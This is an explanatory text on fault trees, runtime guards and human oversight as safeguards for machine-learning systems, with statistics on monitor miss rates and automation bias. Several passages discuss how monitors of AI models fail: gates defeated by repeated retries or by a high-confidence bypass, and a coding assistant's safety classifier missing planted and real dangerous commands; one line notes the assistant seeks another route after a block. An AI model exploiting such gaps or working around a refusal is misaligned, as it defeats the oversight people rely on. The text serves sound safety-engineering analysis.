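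A *bow-tie diagram* joins a fault tree to an event tree. The fault tree lies on its side to the left, with its causes leading to an event in the middle, and the event tree fans out to the right. Safeguards on the left prevent the central event, and those on the right limit its consequences. Most bow ties are simplified drawings without probabilities. They are popular in the oil and gas industry, where Shell was an early user, because they let people check quickly that every path has a safeguard.

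Whether a safeguard prevents or limits depends on the top event, which sits in the middle of the bow tie. If the top event is "the train drags a person", the interlock moves to the left and its failure goes under an AND gate. In the process industries, the top event is often a loss of control over something dangerous, such as gas escaping from a vessel, and injuries come later, on the right. A bow tie drawn that way for the train might have "the door starts to close on a person" in the middle, with the pressure sensor as a safeguard on the right. Two analysts can put the sensor on different sides and both be correct, but they need to agree on the top event before they compare probabilities.

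### Certifying the safeguard instead of the model

Whoever has to approve the door for public use can ask for evidence about the model or about the safeguard. Evidence about the model is hard to get. Bloomfield and Rushby have long experience with critical systems such as aircraft, where confidence in software comes from a strong understanding of how it works. Nobody yet understands a learned model in that way, so its engineers have to rely on random testing and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the resulting confidence very low.

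Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a *guard* around the model, a component that checks the system's behaviour while it runs, and concentrating the evidence there. This works when a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. A guard may need only a few outside measurements, much as a vet can monitor an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Apart from proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024 relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. They found no mention of guards in these frameworks.

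One version of the idea is the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable but untrusted controller, a less capable but safe one, and a monitor that selects which of them is in control. Engineers designed it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and, according to *GURU* (2026), have since used it in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority to situations in which the safety conditions hold, rather than to make the controller fully verifiable.

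In a fault tree, certifying only the safeguard amounts to setting W to 1. The approval then makes no claim about the model, so the safeguard has to be good enough for a model that is always wrong. This is expensive. With the numbers above, and leaving the override aside, a door with a useless camera side and one pressure sensor traps somebody once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 closings

or once a day on that railway. To match the camera and sensor together, at one trapping in ten billion, the sensor alone could fail only once in ten million times. A modest claim about the model helps a great deal. If the engineers can show that the camera side misses at most one person in 100, the sensor may fail once in 100,000 times.

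This effort lets the developers retrain or replace the model without restarting the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), sets out when this holds. Their system has a gate that admits or rejects each action a model proposes, and a certified fallback that takes over after a rejection. One condition is that nothing can bypass the gate. If the model can sometimes reach the motor directly, the gate guarantees nothing on those occasions. A rule that waives the check whenever the model reports high confidence is also a bypass, since a bad model can always report high confidence.

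A gate that judges each proposal separately has a less obvious flaw. Suppose that it wrongly admits 5 percent of dangerous actions, and that the model may try again after a rejection. If every proposal is dangerous and the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that one gets through within ten tries is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

and within fifty tries it is 0.92. Nobody has to attack the gate for this to happen, because many planning programs normally work by proposing and retrying. The figure does depend on independence. If the gate makes the same mistake about every proposal, ten tries are no worse than one, and in the least favourable case the chance is 50 percent.

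Wan and colleagues' solution is for the gate to work out the whole set of safe actions in advance. It estimates the range of states that the system could be in, given what the sensors show, and admits only actions that are safe in all of them. Retrying is then pointless, since each action is either in the set or not. They prove that the probability of a safety violation is at most

Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

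Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range. Each ε is the chance that the gate miscalculates the set at one step, and T is the number of steps. η is the chance that the safety argument made at the design stage does not hold. If the gate calculates the set exactly, every ε is zero and only Γ + η remains. The formula has no term for the model. A bad model makes the system fall back more often but does not raise the limit on the danger.

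The sensors can still defeat the scheme. Wan and colleagues prove a second result about two states that call for different decisions:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the gate's risk of admitting a dangerous action in one state, β is its chance of refusing the same action in the other state, where it is safe, and δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a sensor cannot tell a thin hand from an empty doorway, δ is 0, so a gate that lets the door close on 99 percent of empty doorways has at least a 99 percent risk of letting it close on a hand. No gate using that sensor can avoid this tradeoff, so the designer needs a better sensor or a door that is harmless to hands.

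A safe fallback also reduces performance. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) regard the limited abilities of verifiable monitors as a major bottleneck in autonomous vehicles. They let the monitor use the learned model's outputs, which designers normally forbid, and derive conditions under which this does not weaken the guarantee. These conditions are needed because a monitor that uses the model's outputs can lose its independence from the model.

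The National Academies' report goes further and calls for redesigning the learned components themselves, so that they keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for. This is difficult, but guards don't remove the need for it everywhere. A pressure sensor can establish that something is touching a door, but no equally simple device can establish that a shape 100 metres ahead of a vehicle is a person. The report suggests slowing down and moving closer when the vision system cannot identify an object. This is a good safeguard when the system is uncertain, but it does not protect a person whom the model has confidently mistaken for a shadow. A guard against that error may need its own learned model, whose mistakes then enter the tree as another basic event.

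## How often a safeguard fails when it is needed

So far we have assumed that the pressure sensor in the train door fails once in 1,000 times, only because that number is easy to multiply by. A real railway would have to find out the sensor's *probability of failure on demand*, or PFD. A *demand* is an occasion when a safeguard is needed because the model has erred, and the PFD is the share of demands in which the safeguard does not do its job.

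Engineers often quote the inverse of the PFD, the *risk reduction factor*. A sensor with a PFD of 0.001 has a factor of 1,000. According to the US Department of Energy, engineers typically specify these factors in steps of ten.

### Only the model's errors count

Written out in full, the probability of the harm with one safeguard is

P(H) = P(E) × P(W given E) × P(S given E and W)

The last factor is the safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD). Performance on ordinary traffic is almost no guide to it. If a model errs once in 10,000 cases, a disconnected checker that lets every output through is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, but its PFD is 1 because it misses every error.

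*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a paper on monitors for the large language models behind chatbots, distinguishes two error rates. The missed detection risk is the chance that the monitor raises no alarm on an unsafe text, and the false alarm risk is the chance that it raises an alarm on a safe text. Neither rate depends on how common unsafe texts are.

Published figures sometimes need converting before they can go into a fault tree. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. By a strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images. One monitor, which checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range, left a "residual hazard" of 0.156. That figure is a share of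 all the images. The monitor's miss rate is the share of the model's errors that it failed to catch, which is 0.156 / 0.202, or 77 percent.

### What a clean record proves

Say that a safeguard goes through n demands without failing once. If its PFD is p and the demands are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

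because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The value 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the PFD. A safeguard any worse than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every time. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, the safeguard therefore has to get through about 3,000 demands without a failure. If it fails once along the way, the number rises to about 4,700.

The 3,000 are errors by the model, and if it errs once in 10,000 cases, it takes about 30 million natural cases to produce them. For the train door, a case is an occupied doorway, which occurs in about 1,000 of the railway's million daily closings. The railway would have to collect data for 82 years without changing the model.

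Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. They interpret 95 percent confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. An analyst who enters only a failure probability of 0.001 in the fault tree after a test with no failures leaves out the confidence in that estimate.

A small test leaves a safeguard's failure rate uncertain. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checks that, while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector reports the person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The detector failed in 31 of 100 drives made difficult by rain, fog, glare and obstructions, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor's observed miss rate is 6.5 percent, but with only 31 demands the upper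 bound is about 19 percent.

In both misses, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule did not cover that error, so the monitor would miss it every time. The test also favours the monitor, because Yang and Wang counted failures by the same rule they had built the monitor to check.

### Made-up errors and real ones

Few developers can wait for thousands of natural errors, so they create errors or select existing ones. How well this works depends on the safeguard. A pressure sensor responds to touch, regardless of why the camera made a mistake. A technician can therefore make the door close on a foam arm 3,000 times in a few days, and each closing is a fair test of the sensor as long as the arm resembles the limbs that the camera misses. If the camera mostly misses thin hands and the foam arm is thick, the test will underestimate how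 often the sensor fails.

A checker that looks at the same picture as the model is harder to test, because the made-up errors have to resemble the model's own. Suppose that nine in ten of the model's errors involve dark pictures, where the checker misses 1 percent, and one in ten involves a wheelchair user, where it misses half. Its PFD is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

A test with 10,000 artificially darkened pictures would put the probability of failure on demand (PFD) close to 0.01 with a very small margin of error, but that estimate would be wrong.

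The National Academies describe the same difficulty with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The measured error rate is valid only if the unfamiliar inputs in the test are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before the system is in use. Unfamiliar inputs are also hard to collect, because engineers who find one usually want to train the model on it, and then it is no longer unfamiliar. Similarly, anyone who has collected 3,000 of a model's errors will be tempted to retrain the model, and the new model will make different errors.

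Tests of one commercial safeguard show how much its measured failure rate depends on which errors are tested. Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands on the user's computer. In its "auto mode", a separate model called the classifier decides whether to block a command that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests on real and generated actions from March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a later test in which the company planted a dangerous command in each session. This report has only a second-hand account of a stress test by other people, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, so those figures deserve some caution.

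| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands in a coding study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic changed the classifier over this period, but the type of error probably explains more of the spread in miss rates. The stress test put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other to find the limits of the classifier's ability to tell them apart, so its 81 percent miss rate is compatible with the 17 percent in employees' sessions. A PFD describes how a safeguard performs on a particular set of demands, and is hard to interpret without knowing what those demands were.

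Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number". In most of the misses that its staff examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for a proposed change to be cleaned up has not agreed to have its history overwritten. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such actions could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample may also be biased because it includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well overlook those too.

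Made-up errors are better for comparing two versions of a safeguard. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real programming sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, which cut its miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the result is good evidence that the new version is better. But Anthropic warns against taking 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, which is the rate a fault tree requires.

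### Faults that nobody notices

A safeguard that passed every test last spring may no longer work. On the railway, the camera misses a person in a doorway about once in ten days across 2,000 doors, so the sensor in any one door is needed about once in 55 years. If that sensor's cable breaks, the door still opens and closes as usual. Safety engineers call this a *latent fault*, a safeguard failure that nobody notices until the safeguard is needed.

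Regular tests limit how long such a fault can last. Let the sensor break λ times a year on average, and let a technician test it every T years. Between two tests there are λT breakdowns on average. Each can happen at any time in the interval, so it stays hidden for T/2 on average. The share of time for which the sensor is dead is therefore about

λT × (T/2) / T = λT / 2

With 0.1 failures a year and yearly tests, the formula λT/2 gives a 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5 percent chance that the safeguard fails when it is needed. With monthly tests, the chance is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4 percent. The formula is an approximation for small values of λT. The exact figure for yearly tests is 4.8 percent.

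The time spent dead can easily matter more than anything the sensor does while it works. Suppose that a working sensor fails on only one demand in 1,000, but that the sensor is dead 5 percent of the time. Its PFD is

1 − 0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.051

so the hoped-for thousandfold reduction in risk is only about twentyfold. A better sensor would hardly help. Testing it every month would bring the PFD down to about 0.005.

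The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that somebody repairs it at once. Suppose the monthly test misses one fault in ten, perhaps because the technician presses the middle of the door edge and never the ends. The missed faults occur 0.01 times a year and last until the railway replaces the sensor, say after ten years. These faults alone make the sensor ineffective for 0.01 × 10 / 2 = 5 percent of the time, which cancels most of the benefit of monthly testing.

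Software can stop working without anyone noticing, even though it does not wear out. An update can break the connection between a checker and the motor, or somebody can switch the checker off for maintenance and forget to turn it back on. To detect such failures, a computer can send a known wrong prediction through the whole chain every night and check whether the door stays open. This test will find a broken connection but not a blind spot, since a checker can pass the same test every night and still miss every wheelchair user.

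### The price in false alarms

A checker can achieve a PFD of zero by rejecting everything. One of the runway monitors, which checks simple image properties such as brightness and the amount of edges, did this on severely blurred images. It caught all of the model's errors but also rejected the 38 percent of images that the model got right. On images with a different, medium-strength blur, the same monitor missed 85 percent of the errors.

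On the ordinary test images, each of the three monitors missed between 77 and 80 percent of the model's errors and rejected between 8 and 20 percent of its correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many correct answers are not ready for safety-critical use.

Even a much better checker raises mostly false alarms if the model is rarely wrong. Take one that catches 99 percent of errors and flags 1 percent of correct outputs, and let the model err once in 10,000 times. Out of a million outputs,

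- 100 are wrong, and the checker flags 99 of them
- 999,900 are correct, and the checker flags 9,999 of them

That makes 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are right, or about one in 100. The share falls as the model improves, to about one in 1,000 if the model errs only once in 100,000 times. For half of the alarms to be right at the original error rate, the checker would have to flag only about one in 10,000 correct outputs.

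False alarm rates are much easier to measure than miss rates because correct outputs are plentiful, but the same statistics apply. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 easy drives and give an upper bound of 3.6 percent, slightly above 3/n because they used a stricter, two-sided interval. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) tests a gate for AI systems that act on their own and, from no false alarms in 10,000 samples, calculates an upper bound of 3.84 in 10,000. Those samples came from templates that matched the gate's design, so they could not show whether the gate catches other kinds of hostile content. The paper therefore adds a test with text from ten language models.

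Designers usually have to accept more misses to get fewer false alarms. Auto mode's classifier, for example, has two stages. The first, a fast filter instructed to block when in doubt, missed 6.6 percent of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. A slower second stage then rechecks the actions the filter flagged. It can clear them but can't flag new ones, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent and misses rose to 17 percent. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), about one in 90 of the actions flagged by the filter would be dangerous, compared with one in six of those blocked by the full system.

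Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a false alarm. In auto mode, the assistant usually needs one more attempt, because it receives the refusal and looks for another way. In a car, Yang and Wang point out, a false alarm could cause sudden braking on a clear highway, which is itself dangerous. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes 10,000 simulated runs of a robot arm working near a person. Each safeguard made the runs safer, but together they also interrupted some tasks that the robot would have completed safely. The institute considered the lost productivity acceptable. If the alarms go to a person, frequent false ones also affect how carefully that person checks later ones.

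### How much credit a safeguard can earn

Refineries and chemical plants have had to estimate the reliability of their safeguards for decades, and their industry limits how reliable a plant may claim they are. They use *layer of protection analysis*, in which a team estimates how often something will go wrong and then credits each safeguard, or "protection layer", with a certain probability of failure on demand (PFD). Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft annex on the method from IEC 61511, the industry's international safety standard. The second edition of the standard, IEC (2016), keeps such an annex as guidance.

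Under the draft, a safeguard counts as an independent layer only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90 percent of the time. It must also be designed for the particular hazard and be independent of the other layers. Its design must deal with both systematic and random failures, and the plant must be able to test the safeguard regularly.

Some safeguards get limited credit however good their record is. In the draft's example, a chemical reactor's ordinary control system shuts off the steam when the temperature gets too high. The staff had never seen a failure that would disable this function, but the control system is still counted as failing one in every ten times it is needed, the lowest rate the draft allows for it. The engineering firm Kenexis gives the same limit, a risk reduction factor of 10, in its explanation of the standard.

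The reactor also has a relief valve. Workers remove and test it once a year, and in 15 years they had never found it blocked. The team credits it with a PFD of 0.01, but the valve's own record is too short to show that. Fifteen years without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/15 = 0.2 a year, and with yearly tests that allows a PFD of 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1. The team's figure is ten times lower, so it has to rest on experience with relief valves in general, for which the draft lists 0.01 as a typical value, and there is no comparable history for a newly trained checker.

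IEC 61511's tenfold minimum is a useful test for programming assistants and runway detectors, although the standard was not written for them. None of the runway monitors comes close, since each stops less than a quarter of the model's errors. Auto mode's classifier reduces real dangerous actions about sixfold, based on its 17 percent miss rate. Yang and Wang's monitor achieved a fifteenfold reduction over 31 demands, but the upper bound of 19 percent on its failure rate supports only a fivefold one. The classifier does meet the minimum on data leaks generated for testing, with about a seventeenfold reduction, if those are an acceptable stand-in for real leaks.

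A sixfold reduction in deleted files is well worth having, particularly for users who would otherwise run the assistant with no checks. But the fault tree should list the checker's failure probability as 0.17. Using the relief valve's 0.01 instead would make the harm look seventeen times rarer than the evidence supports.

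## Human oversight as a safeguard

In many systems, the last safeguard is a person who reviews the model's answer and can reject it. In a fault tree, the event "the person does not stop the error" goes under the AND gate, like the failure of any other safeguard.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, drew such a tree for a hospital. A model searches patients' scans for tumours, and physicians interpret its output and decide on the treatment. The model cannot act on a patient directly. Slightly simplified, the tree is:

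```
The patient receives the wrong treatment
└── OR
    ├── The staff administer the treatment wrongly
    └── The physicians prescribe the wrong treatment
        └── AND
            ├── The model's output is wrong
            │   └── OR
            │       ├── The input is faulty or incomplete
            │       └── The model itself fails
            └── The physicians do not recognize the error
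```

Mercolli and colleagues combine the tree with failure mode and effects analysis, a method that goes through a process step by step and scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores shows which failures need attention first. A model that is not robust, so that small changes in a scan can upset its output, scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection:

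3 × 8 × 10 = 240

This is the highest score in the process. Input that the model cannot handle scores 30, and a hardware failure scores 5. The numbers are illustrative, and the 10 reflects a bad case, in which the hospital chooses a treatment without an experienced specialist reviewing the images.

Because of the AND gate, the model's error harms a patient only if the physicians also miss it. In principle, the hospital could therefore put all its effort into the physicians' review. If they recognized every error, even a very unreliable model would do no harm, and the hospital could lower the detection score from 10 to 2, which would reduce the product to 48. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that an unreliable model can be part of a safe workflow, but they warn that only one step would then protect the patient from the model's failure. They recommend several barriers, along with regular tests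 in which the hospital feeds the model corrupted or deliberately misleading scans.

They also doubt that multiplying such scores makes sense. On the detection scale, for example, a score of 10 means that more than 20 percent of failures go undetected, and a score of 1 means that fewer than one in 10,000 do. Moving from 10 to 1 divides the product of the scores by ten but the probability that a failure goes undetected by at least 2,000. A fault tree avoids this problem by using the probability itself, but somebody then has to find out how often physicians overlook a wrong output. If physicians overlook more than one in five, the detection score stays at 10 despite their review.

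### Five ways for oversight to fail

"The physicians do not recognize the error" is too narrow a description of the safeguard's failure, because a physician can recognize an error and still not stop it. A fuller version has five branches:

```
The reviewer does not stop the error
└── OR
    ├── The case never reaches the reviewer (N)
    ├── The reviewer does not notice the error (U)
    ├── The reviewer notices it but accepts the answer (A)
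    ├── The reviewer lacks the time or authority to act (L)
    └── The intervention does not work (I)
```

Suppose the hospital asks physicians to look only at scans the model marks as suspicious. If the model confidently overlooks a tumour, nobody sees that scan (N). If physicians see every scan, one may check only the areas the model has marked and miss a tumour elsewhere (U). Another may think a spot looks malignant but defer to the model when it calls the spot harmless (A). A junior doctor may be sure the model is wrong but lack the authority to overrule it or the time to act (L). Or she may correct the report after the treatment software has already copied the old version (I).

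Since every patient is exposed, the formula for harm caused by the model's error is

H = W · (N + U + A + L + I)

and any one of the five defeats the safeguard. Some invented numbers show how this adds up. Let 95 percent of the model's errors reach a reviewer, who notices 80 percent of those. She rejects 90 percent of the errors she notices, has the time and authority to act on 95 percent of the ones she rejects, and her intervention works 98 percent of the time. The chance that she stops an error is

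0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.64

so oversight fails 36 percent of the time, although no single step looks terrible. A reviewer who noticed every error would still fail to stop 20 percent of them. Training people to spot mistakes is therefore a limited remedy if the other four branches stay as they are.

The last two branches are easy to overlook because a person is formally in charge. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that the most critical problem with badly designed oversight is that it can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone who merely happens to be nearby does not count as overseeing the system. An organization has to assign oversight to particular people and train them.

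Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs from slower kinds of oversight. A radiologist who corrects a report before treatment is a safeguard against that error. A developer who retrains the model after noticing over several weeks that it is getting worse makes future errors rarer. In the tree, the developer's work lowers the probability of W but does not belong under the AND gate, because it comes too late for the patient whose scan the model has already misread.

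A reviewer can also cause harm. If a physician overrules a correct output, the patient may get the wrong treatment without any error by the model. An analyst should enter this as a separate branch under an OR gate.

### The miss rate that belongs in the tree

A hospital may know how often its physicians misread scans on their own, but this rate is probably too low to use as the probability that they miss the model's error. Scans that confuse the model are likely to be harder than average for people too. Seeing the model's answer also changes how a physician reads the scan, because people tend to rely too much on automated answers and discount evidence against them, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

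What the tree needs is

P(the reviewer does not stop the error, given that the model is wrong and the reviewer has seen its answer)

A team's overall accuracy can hide this number completely. Say that a model is right in 95 percent of cases, and that a physician working alone is right in 90 percent. Working together, they are right in 99 percent of the cases where the model is right and in 40 percent of the cases where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

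0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.96

which is better than either achieves alone. The hospital has good reason to be pleased with the arrangement. As a safeguard, though, the physician misses 60 percent of the model's errors. An analyst who assumed that she would miss only 10 percent, her error rate when working alone, would expect a wrong output to get past her in 0.5 percent of cases. The true figure is 3 percent.

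This is also why studies that find AI assistance helps and studies that find automation bias can both be right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals that found both effects. Correct AI support made them ten times as likely to decide accurately (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect support made them much less accurate than they were without help.

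### What the experiments found

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured almost exactly the quantity required for the fault tree. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, twelve were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience, and the last column of the table is calculated from those results.

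| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Wrong ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions didn't cause all of those errors, because the same radiologists misrated nearly a fifth of the images that came with a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to a clinic. The experiment used no real AI product, so it measured how people respond to advice they attribute to one. The share of wrong suggestions, 30 percent after the first ten, was presumably much higher than a hospital would tolerate. In a clinic, radiologists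 who saw fewer errors might trust the system even more, or the errors might be more obvious than those in the experiment.

Later studies report rates that look far lower. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI model's estimates. The model improved their overall performance, but in about 7 percent of consultations, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the model's estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

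This 7 percent is a share of all consultations, including those in which the model was right, so it is not a miss rate. If the model were wrong in one case in five (an invented figure), experts would have given up a correct judgment in 35 percent of the cases in which it was wrong. The 7 percent also leaves out cases in which the expert was already wrong without the model and the model did not help.

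Because of the two-week break, the pathology experiment cannot show whether the experts failed to notice the error or noticed it and gave in. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) isolates the second possibility. People from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public made an identification, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers counted cases in which someone abandoned their own answer for incorrect advice. The rate was 9.0 percent (143 cases) in one group and 3.9 percent (20 cases) in the other. These people had just given a different answer, so they must have noticed the disagreement. As the researchers acknowledge, the design cannot detect errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A tumour that the model overlooks is one such problem, and possibly more dangerous than a false suggestion,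 since the physician sees nothing on the screen to disagree with.

#### When people meet the model halfway

The pathologists did not simply accept or reject the model's estimates. Many ended up somewhere in between. Psychologists measure this with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

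If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, the AI estimates 70 percent and she settles on 55 percent, she has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

Moving halfway is a weak safeguard, though it is often sensible because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either. The pathologist in the example only halved the model's error, so whether the patient comes to harm depends on the treatment threshold. Her compromise is good enough if doctors treat above 60 percent, but if they treat above 50 percent, the model's error has changed the treatment even though she never accepted the model's answer. For outputs like these, "the reviewer does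 not stop the error" has to mean that the final estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold.

#### Time and effort

Half of the images in the pathology experiment had a time limit. The limit made the experts rely more on the model, and the wrong answers they adopted were further from the truth, though they did not adopt wrong answers more often. More experienced experts relied on the model less. Experts who felt confident while using the model relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she is checking carefully.

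The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Requiring a written explanation to reject an output, but only one click to accept it, therefore raises the probability of A, whatever the reviewer's skill.

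### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each miss one error in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 only if the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. She may be less likely to if she assumes that her colleague has checked the case properly, or if the same misleading information fools them both. Automatic safeguards can fail together for similar reasons.

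Engineers in the nuclear industry have a standard way of estimating this effect for people. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983, has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are versions of a single one. If k is the chance that the second person errs when nothing links the two errors, and a is the degree of dependence, then the chance that the second person errs after the first has erred is

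a + (1 − a) × k

After a first error, the second follows automatically in a fraction *a* of cases and occurs at its ordinary rate in the rest. THERP sets *a* at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. The table shows the results for two reviewers who each miss 1 percent of errors.

| Dependence | Formula | Second misses after the first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
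| Zero | k | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Even at low dependence, the second reviewer cuts misses by a factor of 17 rather than 100. At high dependence, she only halves them, which is a small benefit for the cost of employing her.

One percent is also very optimistic given the experiments on automation bias. If each reviewer misses half of the model's errors, two independent reviewers both miss 25 percent, and with low dependence the figure is 26 percent. Dependence hardly matters here because a second reviewer this poor adds little even when independent, so improving one reviewer is more useful than adding another poor one.

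The three intermediate weights look precise, but Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for them. The 1983 handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, and engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate a from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear power plant. For one pair of actions, the first failed in five of 15 trials, and in one of those five the second failed too. They assume that an unconnected error would occur once in 1,000 times, so

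a = (1/5 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.20

The eight pairs listed range from 20 to 100 percent, but they are weak evidence that THERP's low and moderate levels underestimate dependence, because the numbers of failures are tiny. With at most five first failures per pair, a single joint failure puts a at about 20 percent or more, so the experiment could hardly have produced an estimate of 5 percent for any of these pairs. The data also come from successive actions by one operator, and errors by two people are probably less dependent on each other than successive errors by one person.

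The US nuclear regulator has since issued a newer method, called IDHEAS-DEP. Analysts first check whether two errors are related in a way that could make one lead to the other. If they are, but the dependence is not complete, the analysts estimate how the first error changes the situation in which the second person acts. For two radiologists, that means asking whether the second one sees an unmarked scan or one with the model's markings and a colleague's signature.

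### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, policing and recruitment. Gaube and colleagues describe this requirement as a way to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. The article explicitly requires that the design let overseers remain aware of automation bias. Under another article, the organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training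 and authority.

These duties cover most branches in the tree for failed oversight. The rules on monitoring and interpretation concern errors that nobody notices (U), awareness of automation bias concerns errors that somebody notices and accepts (A), and the stop button concerns interventions that do not work (I). But Article 14 does not set a maximum miss rate. A provider could build every required feature and still not know whether the overseers catch 90% of errors or 20%.

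For remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Such systems are most likely to be used in these fields.

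In the fault tree for "the police stop an innocent person because of a false match", this rule adds a second reviewer under the AND gate. The word "separately" is meant to limit dependence between the reviewers, by ruling out a second officer who just countersigns the first one's decision. It does less about the evidence they share, since both officers see the same pair of photographs and know that the system has matched them. If two people look alike, the model and both officers may all mistake one for the other. The preamble to the law also allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers. An operator who has already acted on many correct matches that day may not judge the next one with an open mind.

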